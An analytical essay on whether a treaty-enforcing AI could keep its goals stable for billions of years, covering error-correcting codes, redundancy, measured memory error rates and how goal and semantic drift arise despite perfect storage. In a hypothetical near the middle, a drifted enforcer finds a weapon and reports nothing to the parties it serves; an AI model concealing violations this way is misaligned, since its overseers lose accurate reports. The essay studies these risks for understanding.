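# Keeping an enforcing AI's goals stable for billions of years: error correction, redundancy and their limits

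## What an enforcing AI is and what could change in it

An enforcing AI, or enforcer, is an AI system (or a group of them) to which the parties to an agreement give the job and the power of making everyone keep it. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from writing about the very long-term future, in which several authors propose enforcers as a way to make agreements last for millions or billions of years. No state, church or treaty has lasted nearly that long. The proposals work only if the enforcer serves the same terms for all that time, so they depend on what in it could change.

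Suppose two powers, A and B, divide a group of star systems equally. Their treaty contains the clause "neither party shall place a weapon in the other's half", and they hand its enforcement to an AI with its own telescopes, inspection ships and weapons. The mandate is the clause in whatever form the enforcer stores it, which might be a text, a program, or a whole stored mind that knows what A and B meant. The interpreter is the part of the enforcer that decides what the mandate requires in a particular case, such as whether a mining charge counts as a weapon.

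### Why rivals might want one

A and B need not share any values. Suppose A wants to fill its systems with people and B wants to leave its own untouched. Each would rather have everything, and could go to war for it. If each has an even chance of winning and war would ruin a fifth of the total, each can expect to get 40% on average from fighting (half of the remaining 80%). An even, peaceful split gives each 50%, so both do better by dividing, but only if the division holds. If B expects A to outgrow it and move weapons up to B's systems in a thousand years, B may do better to fight now, while the odds are still even.

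This is a commitment problem, and the 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides* proposes AI enforcement as the way out. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power cannot trust a rising one's promises and may prefer to fight while it can. The essay starts from the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rivals can almost always find some settlement they would both prefer to war. People within a state can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them, but rival powers have never had a body they would trust with enough force to do the same. The essay argues that an AI in control of weapons might be such a body, because it could come with strong guarantees that it will follow a given set of rules indefinitely. The rivals' own AI systems could work out the terms, train the enforcer jointly, and hold its weights (the learned numbers that determine how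 a neural network behaves) in joint custody.

The essay is explicitly speculative. It concedes that inspecting a system's weights does not by itself show how the system will behave, and that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system. It replies that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. That seems like a good reason to sign the deal, but it is a poor reason to expect the deal to last, because a risk that A and B can accept for a century accumulates over a million centuries, and the essay gives no mechanism for keeping the rules fixed.

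### A recipe in four steps

For mechanism the place to look is Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He begins with a simpler case than A and B, a single dominant power that wants to fix a constitution for good after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task at least as well as a human. That power would take four steps:

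1. Align an AGI to the constitution, so that it understands the document and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. Empower the AGI to enforce it. The AGI might run the country outright. Alternatively, the dominant power could design all military and police machines to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal machines, and to defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all.
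4. Reload the original AGI to check whether the versions on duty, which have gone on learning, still hold to their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of the American founders and asking them what they meant. A reference version is a stored, unchanged original of this kind.

Two countries could follow the same steps to enforce a treaty, but they would also need a way to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot on both sides is aligned with it. MacAskill thinks that future advances in interpretability, the study of what a network's weights encode, could make this possible "in principle at least". This is a demanding requirement for A and B, because each must verify every armed machine in the other's half. MacAskill expects that both sides would often gain from such treaties, though not necessarily from ones without an end date.

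A and B need no enforcer if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, which the Forethought essay considers plausible. Each power could then hold its half indefinitely, whatever the other did. The weapons clause matters only if a weapon close to the other side's worlds would make a real difference.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, describes a more modest arrangement in which states keep their own AI agents, which follow instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. A's agents would refuse to send a gun platform into B's half, but if A sent one by other means, they would not hunt for it, whereas an armed enforcer would. The fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* is closer to the case of A and B. In it, three AIs split space 50/25/25 and design a fourth to enforce the split, though they are not "entirely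 confident" that its goals are the ones they intended.

### The claim that it could last

MacAskill is summarising a longer argument from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They use "lock-in" to mean that some important feature of the long-term future becomes far less uncertain. They too suggest that rivals with serious disagreements could jointly design an AI that embodies a compromise and then arm it to enforce that compromise.

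Their central claim has three parts, all of which assume that AGI exists. First, people could preserve very detailed statements of values far into the future without losing any information. Second, with enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them or the values implied that they should stop. Third, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep pursuing those values for at least millions of years, perhaps trillions.

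This claim is about feasibility. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI reliably, but they suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. They call the arguments about storing information and fending off outside threats solid. They are less sure that the systems would stay faithful, because although they know of no convincing objection to total stability, they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

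The paper is most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. A and B do not have that option, because their treaty is about star systems. For billions of years in space, the paper adds the hazards of alien civilisations, unpredictable physical events and the technological progress that space travel requires. Leaving aliens aside, it still considers it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. The estimate it calls fairly robust is lower, a probability of at least 20% that stability on such scales is feasible.

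If A and B could each defeat the enforcer, it could only advise them. To meet the condition about military power, they would have to give it enough force that neither could defeat it, even in secret and even after a million years of growth. After that, they could not easily correct it if it went wrong.

### Five things that can change

The agreement can fail in at least five places: the stored mandate, the execution of the program, what the system has learned, how it interprets the mandate, and the world the mandate applies to.

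The first thing that could change is the stored mandate. If it is a line of text, decay of the storage medium can corrupt it. Losing the first letter of "neither", for example, would leave the enforcer with "either party shall place a weapon in the other's half", which is close to the opposite of what A and B signed.

The computer can also make a mistake when the text is intact. The enforcer has to calculate where each object is, and one faulty step could place A's gun platform on A's side of the boundary when it is on B's, so the enforcer would leave it alone. The lost letter and the faulty step are both bit corruption, an unintended change in stored data or in a step of computation. Engineers have strong defences against it, chiefly error-correcting codes.

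Those defences do not cover what the system learns. An enforcer that deals with two living powers must learn how they behave. Suppose that for a million years every formal accusation has led to a crisis and no quiet warning has. The enforcer learns to avoid accusations and eventually pursues calm on the border for its own sake. When it then finds one of B's weapons in A's half, it reports nothing, even though no bits have been corrupted. This is goal drift (many authors call it value drift), meaning any unauthorised change over time in what a system pursues. An enforcer that follows a treaty amendment agreed by A and B has not drifted, because that change is authorised. The size of the danger depends partly on design. If engineers could keep an AI's goals cleanly apart from the rest of its thinking, learning would not change them. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human values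 seem to be spread across many heuristics and habits of thought, and an AGI's might be as well.

An enforcer's interpretation of the clause can change even if its devotion to the clause does not. Suppose B builds mirrors that propel cargo ships with reflected light, and sets up a weak one in A's half. The interpreter rules that it is not a weapon. The next mirror is slightly stronger, and the interpreter relies on the earlier ruling to allow it. After ten thousand such rulings, the interpreter allows a mirror that could burn a city, which it would have immediately called a weapon in its first year. This is semantic drift, a form of goal drift in which the stored mandate stays intact but the system's interpretation of what it requires changes.

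The terms overlap a little because bit corruption can cause goal drift. The missing letter in "neither" is bit corruption, and the new aim it gives the enforcer is goal drift. The example is not semantic drift, because the mandate itself has changed.

The last thing that could change is the world. Stars move, and two stars whose velocities differ by ten kilometres a second shift by about 33 light years relative to each other in a million years. Long before a billion years have passed, A's systems and B's will have mixed. If "half" means a region of space, A's home worlds may end up inside B's half, and the enforcer would have to disarm them. If "half" means a list of stars, B may lawfully surround A's capital with weapons mounted at B's own stars. A and B never chose between these readings because both gave the same division when they signed. In the mirror case, the enforcer lost a right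 answer that existed at the start, but this question never had one, so even an enforcer that had not changed at all would fail.

### Failure rates over a billion years

Suppose that each year carries the same small probability r that the enforcer fails for good, meaning that something goes wrong and nobody repairs it. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. For small r this is very nearly

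exp(−r × t),

that is, the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −r × t. With a rate of one in a billion per year and a span of a billion years, r × t is 1, and the chance of survival is exp(−1), or 37%. For a 99% chance, r × t has to be about 0.01, so the rate must be about one in a hundred billion per year.

| Failure rate per year | Survives a million years | Survives a billion years | Survives ten billion years |
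|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 37% | practically nil | practically nil |
| one in a billion | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| one in a hundred billion | 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

The top row is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, that natural disasters pose an existential risk to humanity of about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a civilisation of AI systems would be much hardier, since it would not catch diseases and could keep running on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun. But even an enforcer with an annual risk a thousand times lower than Ord's estimate would probably not last a billion years.

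If several independent things can go wrong, their rates add. With five sources of failure, each at one in a hundred billion per year, the treaty has a 95% chance of lasting a billion years. To get back to 99%, A and B would have to cut each rate to a fifth of that. The largest rate affects the total most. If semantic drift ran at one in a billion per year, the treaty would have a 37% chance of lasting that long even with perfect storage and computation.

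The formula assumes a constant rate, but the real rate could fall. Forethought's essay describes a government that secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Twenty-seven such periods would cover a billion years, and if each carried a 1% risk regardless of its length, the chance of surviving them all would be 76%. The rate could also rise if an enforcer that keeps learning moves further each year from the version that A and B tested. A rate doesn't describe changes that are certain to happen, such as the mixing of A's and B's stars. A and B can deal with that only through how they write the clause, or by leaving someone the power to amend it.

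## Error-correcting codes for storage and computation

Engineers already know how to protect the stored mandate and the execution of the program, two of the five things that can change in an enforcer. They protect both with redundancy, which means keeping more copies or symbols than the information needs so that a machine can find and repair errors.

### Codes that repair

The simplest scheme is repetition. A and B could store three copies of every bit of their clause (every 0 or 1 that encodes its letters). At regular intervals, a machine reads the three copies and resets them all to the majority value. This fails only if two copies of the same bit flip before the next repair. If each copy has a chance p of flipping in that interval, and flips are independent, the chance of failure is about 3p², because there are three possible pairs. With five copies, failure takes three flips, and the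 chance is about 10p³. Each extra pair of copies multiplies the risk by a few times p, so the risk falls exponentially while the storage needed grows linearly.

Tripling everything is wasteful, though. In 1950 the mathematician Richard Hamming published a code that protects four bits with only three extra ones. Number seven positions from 1 to 7, put the message in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and use positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Each check bit watches over a group:

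- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Whoever writes the data chooses each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. The first row below shows the result for the message 1011. In the second row, the bit in position 6 has flipped.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
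| As written | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A machine reading the second row counts the 1s in each group. Group 1 has two, which is even, so its check passes. Group 2 has three and group 4 has one, so both checks fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4, gives 6, the position of the error, and the machine flips that bit back. This works for any single flip because Hamming put each position only in the groups whose numbers add up to it.

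The code cannot correct two flips. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the machine flips position 1, which was correct. It then reads the message as 1000 and reports no problem. Server memory commonly uses a version with one more check bit, which corrects any single error and detects but cannot repair any double error.

Longer blocks allow more efficient codes, and Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 gives the limit. Suppose each stored bit has a chance p of being wrong when a machine reads it back. Then each stored bit can carry at most

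C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of the message. As long as a code packs in less than C, long enough blocks can bring the chance of misreading the message as close to zero as anyone likes. With p at 1%, C is 0.92, so the message needs only about 9% more space than it would on perfect hardware. With p at 10% it needs nearly twice the space. At 50% C is zero, because a bit that is as likely to be wrong as right carries no information. The theorem does not provide the codes, but the best modern ones come close to the limit, as *AGI and Lock-in* notes.

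### Hashes detect changes without repairing them

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. If "neither" in the file loses its first letter and becomes "either", about half the bits of the fingerprint change. An enforcer can detect the change by recomputing the fingerprint and comparing it with the stored one. The chance that random damage leaves the fingerprint unchanged is about one in 10⁷⁷, which is negligible even over a billion years of daily checks.

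A hash mismatch shows only that something in the file has changed, and nobody can reconstruct the damaged part from the hash. To repair the file, the enforcer needs another copy whose hash still matches. If a large file is cut into blocks and each block is hashed separately, the enforcer can find the damaged block and replace only that. Hashes also reduce the number of copies needed, because the enforcer can restore a block from one intact copy and doesn't need a majority of copies to agree.

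Hashes also protect against deliberate changes, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. A and B might find one in a billion years. A saboteur could also avoid detection without such a method by overwriting the stored fingerprint along with the file.

### A petabyte for a billion years

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, calculated how much redundancy an enforcer would need to preserve one petabyte, or 8,000 trillion bits. A written clause would take up far less space, but the mandate might be a whole stored mind. He assumed that each bit has about a 15-in-a-trillion chance of flipping on any day, and that a machine resets every bit to the majority value of its copies once a day. Over a billion years, each bit would be reset 365 billion times.

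With only one copy of each bit, errors can't be repaired because there is no other copy to compare. Each bit flips between five and six times on average, and only 0.4% never flip. A bit that flips an even number of times returns to its correct value, so about half the bits end up wrong, and the petabyte is indistinguishable from random data.

With three copies, two must flip on the same day to make a bit wrong. The daily chance of this for one bit is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 in 10²². Over 365 billion days and 8,000 trillion bits, this gives about two million wrong bits.

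With five copies, a bit is wrong only if at least three of its copies flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 3 in 10³². Multiplying that by the number of bits in a petabyte and the number of days in a billion years gives about 0.0001 expected errors, so there is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right at the end of that time.

The bare clause, "Neither party shall place a weapon in the other's half", is much easier to keep intact because its 54 characters take up only 432 bits. A single copy would suffer its first bit flip after about 420,000 years on average. With three copies and daily repair, the chance of any error in a billion years would be about one in ten million.

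Hashes would save A and B a little storage. If they split the petabyte into thousand-byte blocks and stored a SHA-256 hash for each, which would take 3% more space, four copies would be about as reliable as five copies corrected by majority vote. The saving is small because the frequent repairs provide most of the reliability. If nobody repaired anything for the billion years, Shannon's formula implies that A and B would need more than four billion stored bits for each bit of the message.

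Finnveden then adds protection against larger accidents, such as an earthquake or a careless deletion, by storing the data at five sites. He supposes that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing everything, or about one loss every three years, and that staff replace a lost copy within a day. The data disappear only if all five sites fail on the same day. The chance of that is one in a quadrillion per day, or about 0.04% over a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each site takes 25 times the original storage, which would be impractical for everything a civilisation computes but easy for one mandate.

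### What measured error rates do to the estimate

Finnveden took his bit-flip rate from an answer on a programmers' forum. It applies to working memory, which he thought was probably less stable than long-term storage. The best known of the large field studies found much higher rates.

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) analysed memory errors across most of Google's servers over two and a half years. It reported 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours of operation for each megabit of memory, or 0.6 to 1.7 flips per billion bits per day. This is about 40 to 110 times Finnveden's rate. The table gives the expected number of wrong bits in the petabyte after a billion years of daily repair, if the errors are independent.

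| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits at Finnveden's rate | Wrong bits at the Google rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about half of all bits | about half of all bits |
| 3 | 2 million | 3 billion to 25 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 6 to 140 |
| 7 | practically none | less than 0.000001 |

At the Google rates, A and B need seven copies instead of five. A hundredfold error in the assumed rate adds only two copies, so I would not worry much about the forum answer.

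The clustering of errors is a bigger problem than their number. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* found that a memory module with one correctable error was 13 to 228 times more likely than other modules to have another in the same month. Among the modules that had errors, the worst fifth produced more than 94% of them. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber concluded that most were probably hard errors, caused by physical defects rather than by stray particles, which flip a bit without damaging the hardware. *Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice*, a study covering nearly 300 terabyte-years of memory, also attributes a large fraction of errors to defects. Finnveden's daily reset does not fix a defect, because the broken cell returns the wrong value again after the machine writes back the right one.

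One broken cell may produce thousands of errors, so a count of errors can exaggerate the number of faults. Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2015), in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems*, counted the underlying faults on two supercomputers. On one of them, Hopper, monthly rates were in the low tens of faults per billion hours for each chip, which held about a billion bits. Per bit, that is thousands of times lower than Finnveden's rate. About 79% of Hopper's faults affected a single bit, but others hit a whole row or column of a chip at once. Such a fault can corrupt all five copies of a bit if they sit in the same row, so the copies should be on different chips and preferably in different machines.

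Sridharan and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on the code that servers already use. They estimate that the version that corrects single errors and detects double ones may leave up to 20 errors undetected per billion hours per chip, or up to three or four a day in a petabyte of memory.

Long-term storage has the same problem. *Keeping Bits Safe*, an article by the digital-preservation engineer David Rosenthal, describes a test at the physics laboratory CERN. A program wrote large files to the laboratory's storage systems, checked them over six months, and found that about 1.2 billionths of the data had been permanently corrupted. Per day, that is a little under half of Finnveden's rate, but the lower figure isn't reassuring because it describes errors that got past protection, while Finnveden's describes raw errors. Most of the CERN systems were disk arrays with built-in redundancy.

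### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

Computation needs protection too, because one wrong step can spoil every later one. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. Several separate pieces of hardware perform each small step of the computation, and the most common answer is passed to the next step.

The devices that count the votes can fail too, so von Neumann never relied on a single one. Each value travels on a bundle of wires, and each wire of the next bundle gets its value from its own voting device. Suppose every device takes the majority of three wires, each wire is wrong with probability x, and the device itself gives the wrong output with probability e. If the errors are independent, the next wire is wrong with probability

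e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. With e at 1%, the share of wrong wires settles at about 1.03% and stays there. With e at 10%, it settles at about 15%, so a clear majority of wires are still right. With e at 20%, the share rises from 20% to 26%, 30% and 33% in successive steps, and keeps climbing towards 50%, where the wires carry no information about the original value. The threshold for this device is an error rate of one in six. Above it, the value decays however many wires are in the bundle. Other kinds of components have different thresholds.

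Below the threshold, the chance that most wires in a bundle are wrong falls exponentially with the width of the bundle, so the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *AGI and Lock-in* cites von Neumann and the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger for the result that protecting a computation of w operations against errors raises the number of operations to an amount proportional to w log w. If ten more wires per bundle make failure at any one step a thousand times rarer, an enforcer that has to run a billion times longer needs only thirty more wires per bundle to have the same chance of failing over its whole life.

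These schemes assume that the bundles keep their layout. The mathematician Péter Gács removed that assumption in work published from the 1980s on. He designed arrays of identical cells in which each cell responds only to its neighbours and fails at random with a small probability. Groups of cells act as larger cells, which correct errors too big for the small ones, and groups of those act as still larger cells. Faults can also damage the structure that carries out repairs, but it restores itself. With enough cells, such an array can compute correctly for any desired length of time. However, the construction is very intricate, and Gács's proof covers only extremely low failure rates.

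Present-day processors have error rates far below any of these thresholds, and designers seldom use error-correcting computation outside a few critical uses. The theory is reassuring for an enforcer in that running for a very long time does not by itself make errors accumulate. Like the storage estimate, the theory holds only under certain conditions.

### The conditions behind the numbers

The first condition is that the data are discrete. If a memory cell should hold either 0 or 1 volt and has sagged to 0.9, a machine can restore it to 1, because 0.9 is not a permitted value. If 0.9 were permitted, the machine could not tell whether it was the original value or a damaged one. This condition is easy to meet, because nearly all AI systems run on discrete numbers and, as *AGI and Lock-in* notes, a digital computer can imitate an analog one as precisely as needed. Error correction for quantum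 computers is less mature, but the paper finds no good reason why an AGI would need a quantum computer.

Ensuring that the copies fail independently is much harder. Suppose that one flip in a trillion comes from a cause that also flips most of the other copies of the same bit. At Finnveden's rate, that alone would leave about 44,000 wrong bits in the petabyte after a billion years, and going from five copies to fifty would not remove them. Nobody could measure a share that small in advance. The expected number of errors from independent flips is only 0.0001, so almost all the risk comes from flips with a shared cause.

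Software is one such cause. *Keeping Bits Safe* warns that a bug present in every copy of a storage system can damage the same data in all of them. Rosenthal cites several studies of file and storage software that found bugs capable of losing data in every system they examined. He recommends storing copies on systems of different designs, though that costs more than buying many of the same kind. A and B might each build half of the storage sites without showing the other how. (Copies of a mind can also share errors of judgement, against which different storage hardware is no help.)

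Repair also has to keep working. With five copies at Finnveden's rate, repairing once a year instead of once a day would raise the expected number of wrong bits from 0.0001 to about 13. A single thousand-year interruption in otherwise daily repair would do the same damage. So A and B could repair less often if they added a few copies, but they could not let repairs lapse for long. Frequent repair also takes a lot of bandwidth. Rosenthal estimates that even custom hardware would need the equivalent of three gigabit network connections, running at full speed for a month, to read and check one petabyte. Each repair could also let faulty software overwrite a good copy with a bad one.

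Storage hardware also wears out. If a magnetic disk loses its magnetism, no code can recover what was on it, so someone has to keep moving the data to new equipment. The Long Now Foundation's *one billion years of memory* raises this problem and the danger of ending up with a "billion-year legacy system from hell". If A and B's equipment lasts ten years, they face a hundred million moves in a billion years. A one-in-a-billion chance per move of a mistake that spoils every copy, such as a wrong conversion between formats, adds up to a risk of about 10%. The moves also require working factories, power and materials for the whole period, so the estimate assumes that a functioning civilisation survives.

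### A disaster that destroys every site

Finnveden's figure for the five sites is the product of five factors of 0.1%, so it holds only if the sites fail independently. Suppose that a disaster hits all the sites together once in a billion years on average. By the survival formula, the mandate then has about a 37% chance of lasting a billion years, however many copies of each bit A and B store. To reduce the risk from such disasters to that of the five-copy scheme, they would have to make them rarer than once in ten trillion years.

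*AGI and Lock-in* recognises this limit, noting that if copies were spread across the Earth, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. But the Sun's expansion will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few billion years, so an enforcer that must last longer needs sites elsewhere. Deliberate action is a particular worry with A and B, because each may one day want to be rid of the treaty and probably knows where many of the sites are.

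Spreading the sites over several star systems makes a shared disaster less likely, but it slows down repair. If a site is ten light years from its nearest neighbour, news of its loss takes ten years to arrive, and a fresh copy takes at least ten more to reach the site, even if someone is there to receive it. At Finnveden's rate of one loss every three years, all five sites would soon be gone. If each site failed once in a thousand years, the chance of losing all five within a twenty-year window would still be around 15% over a billion years. At one failure in ten thousand years, that chance drops to about two in a million. So distant sites have to be far sturdier than the ones in Finnveden's calculation, or each has to keep several local backups.

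### How far "properly stored" data are safe

Some people who write about AI online go further than Finnveden and claim that properly stored digital data do not mutate at all, so an AI with hashes and backups could keep the exact statement of its values until the end of time using few resources. *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar claim that deep enough error-correcting codes would probably allow no errors before the end of the universe.

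When errors are random and independent, storing multiple copies can make an uncorrected error very unlikely, even over billions of years. The chance never reaches zero, and with any fixed number of copies an error becomes likely over a long enough period. But at Finnveden's rate, a petabyte stored in five copies would be expected to last about ten trillion years before its first error, and seven copies would extend that to about 10²³ years. Ordinary hard drives already reserve part of their space for error correction, so an AI would not need to be unusually careful to use such codes.

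The weak point is the word "properly", which has to cover independent failures, working repair, bug-free software, a supply of new hardware and the absence of any disaster that reaches every site. In *Keeping Bits Safe*, Rosenthal (2010) questions a similar confidence among people who consider digital preservation a solved problem because they have backups and checksums. He calculates that for a petabyte to have an even chance of surviving a century undamaged, each bit would need a half-life (the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped) of about 60 million times the age of the universe. He argues that no affordable test could confirm that a storage system meets this requirement. The same odds over a billion years would require a half-life ten million times longer.

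Even where the claim holds, it covers only the stored copy, and not what an enforcer on duty goes on to learn.

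## How a goal can shift while every bit stays correct

Suppose A and B solve every problem of storage and computation. Their clause never loses a letter, and the enforcer's processors never take a wrong step. The enforcer's goal could still change. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Codes and redundancy guarantee, at best, that the enforcer stores its data faithfully and executes its program correctly.
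2. The enforcer has to apply its mandate to cases that A and B did not foresee.
3. To do so, it relies on concepts and learned judgement that the text of the mandate does not contain.
4. Correct processing of new information can change those concepts and that judgement.

Even perfect error correction does not guarantee a stable goal, because an error-correcting code restores whatever value the program last wrote. When an enforcing AI learns, its program replaces old stored values with new ones, as its designers intended, and the code then protects the new values.

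*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that error correction gives no protection against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly, but it considers it plausible that learning would shift an AI's goals only very rarely. Even rare shifts add up over a billion years. If the enforcer settles one hard case a year, and each case has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently distorting its judgement, there is practically no chance that its original judgement will last that long.

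The second premise is hard to dispute unless A and B stop inventing things. The enforcer may also create new cases itself. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a fixed statement of values is not enough for an autonomous system, partly because the system's operation changes the world people wrote the statement for. For example, if the enforcer confiscates everything with a gun barrel, A and B have a reason to develop weapons without barrels. The more serious objections are to the third and fourth premises.

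### Texts that outlived their meaning

People have preserved texts almost perfectly for thousands of years while forgetting what parts of them meant. The best-known example is the Rigveda, the oldest of India's Vedas. Priests composed its hymns more than 3,000 years ago and passed them on by memory, using a system of recitation that works much like an error-correcting code.

Pupils learned the same text in several arrangements. In continuous recitation (*samhita*), neighbouring words run together and change each other's sounds. In word-by-word recitation (*pada*), each word stands alone. *Vedic Ritual as Medium* describes a third, intermediate mode called *krama*. If the words are a, b, c and d, the reciter says ab, bc, cd, so each word appears beside both its neighbours. The most elaborate pattern, *ghana*, goes ab, ba, abc, cba, abc, then repeats from b. A word in the middle of a verse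 comes up thirteen times, and a pupil who drops or swaps a word breaks the pattern.

The words of the Vedas survived extremely well. In a passage that Allen (2024) quotes on a mailing list for scholars of India, the Vedic scholar Michael Witzel compares the tradition to a tape-recording of about 1500–500 BCE, which preserved even a musical accent that later speech lost. The comparison is a little generous, since Reigle (2024), in *Frits Staal on the sameness of Vedic recitation*, reports that the pronunciation of the Rigveda's first hymn differs between old LP recordings.

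Their meaning survived less well. The early commentator Yaska, who probably lived around the middle of the first millennium BCE, reports that a scholar named Kautsa considered the hymns meaningless, partly because some of their words are obscure and some of their statements contradict each other. One passage allows only a single Rudra (a storm god), for instance, while another counts thousands. Kautsa may have meant that the hymns work in ritual through their sound alone, not that they were gibberish. Yaska disagreed, arguing that the hymns use the same words as ordinary speech and that a post is not at fault if a blind man fails to see it. But Yaska's own book explains difficult Vedic words, and his readers would hardly have needed it if every reciter had understood the words he recited.

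The Masoretes, Jewish scholars who worked on the text of the Hebrew Bible from about 600 to 1000 CE, used something closer to a checksum. They recorded how many letters, words and verses a book contained, so that a scribe could check a new copy against these counts. A count reveals a dropped letter but not a substituted one, so they also noted unusual spellings and how often each occurred. The word "selah" appears 71 times in the Psalms. Scribes copied it faithfully, but nobody knows for certain what it means. Many scholars suspect it is a musical instruction.

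In both traditions, the people who understood the text died, and their successors had to learn its meaning again. An enforcer does not have to die, so A and B could store a reader along with the text, which neither the priests nor the scribes could do.

### Storing a mind instead of a text

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing a mind that people could question when new dilemmas arise. Writing records too little for anyone to work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. The stored mind could be a detailed computer emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time with A's and B's negotiators, going through borderline cases and learning what the treaty was for.

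This is a good reply to the third premise, because the concepts and the judgement are now part of the mandate and codes can protect them along with everything else. But the stored mind still has to learn about each new case. Suppose that in the year 100 million, A builds an engine in B's half to draw matter off a star. The stored mind has never heard of such an engine. Before it can say whether the engine is a weapon, it has to learn what the engine does, who depends on it and what would happen if someone misused it, and it may need to study physics for years first. The mind that gives the ruling is the stored mind plus all that study, and A and B never met or tested that mind.

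The paper recognises the difficulty. It says that a freshly started judge would be safe from drift caused by irrelevant experience, but that the information essential to a case could itself introduce drift or ambiguity. Different summaries of a complicated situation could also lead to different judgements. If A's engineers write the briefing, the engine is a fuel plant with an excellent safety record. If B's engineers write it, the engine is a device that could boil an ocean. Two copies of the same mind, identical to the last bit when they wake, could rule in opposite ways. (The paper would brief several copies differently and have them compare their conclusions.)

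Storing a mind has one large advantage over leaving a single judge on duty. The enforcer can discard the educated copy after each case, so changes in its judgement do not pile up across cases. But the world moves further from what the stored mind knows every year, so each new copy needs more education than the last.

### Goals in a separate file

A and B could also try to keep the goal in its own file, separate from everything that learns, so that error-correcting codes would be enough to keep it intact.

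It is uncertain whether anyone could build an enforcer that way. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks that preserving goals may be feasible if an AGI is a single agent with a crisp utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. But he also finds it plausible that AGI will be more like a society of interacting parts, with no overall goal written down anywhere and therefore no file to protect. Ecosystems and economies are like this, and he argues that human brains are too, with competing impulses that gain and lose strength over time.

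However, A and B would be designing specifically to keep a goal fixed, which nobody did with ecosystems, economies or brains. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes on how hard it is to isolate values in large systems, also allows that designers may manage to build AIs whose values sit in small, redundantly stored modules, insulated from the rest of the system. Hanson expects much less internal drift in such AIs, but he still expects their values to drift through competition, because some AIs gain influence at the expense of others.

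This could happen to an enforcer made up of many inspection stations. Suppose half the stations read the clause strictly and half leniently, and each has a perfectly protected file. A and B prefer the lenient ones and send them slightly more fuel and spare parts, so their number grows 1% faster per century than that of the strict ones. After 50,000 years, the lenient stations outnumber the strict ones by about 145 to one. The enforcer as a whole has become more lenient about weapons, though no station has changed its goal. A and B could prevent this by keeping the proportions of the two kinds fixed, but they would have to notice the difference first.

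If the protected file contains only the word "weapon", the enforcer must still get its meaning from the part of itself that learns, so the third premise still holds. A and B could instead put a complete weapon-recogniser in the file, train it on the devices of the first century and then freeze it. The meaning of "weapon" could not drift after that, but the recogniser would also never improve, and it might mistake a mirror that can burn a city for a large telescope. A separate file can therefore prevent learning from changing how much the enforcer cares about the clause, but it cannot keep the meaning of "weapon" both fixed and up to date.

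*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) makes a much more general claim, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy. It argues that no rule, however precisely worded, can contain the criteria for its own application, so every new case requires a judgement based on values outside the rule. The argument about enforcers does not depend on so strong a claim, because a ten-word clause that never defines "weapon" plainly leaves much for its interpreter to decide.

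### When the model of the world changes

A precise utility function can stop making sense if the enforcer finds a better theory of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists and what states it can be in. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines, using classical physics, by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so its goal may refer to things that its new model does not contain.

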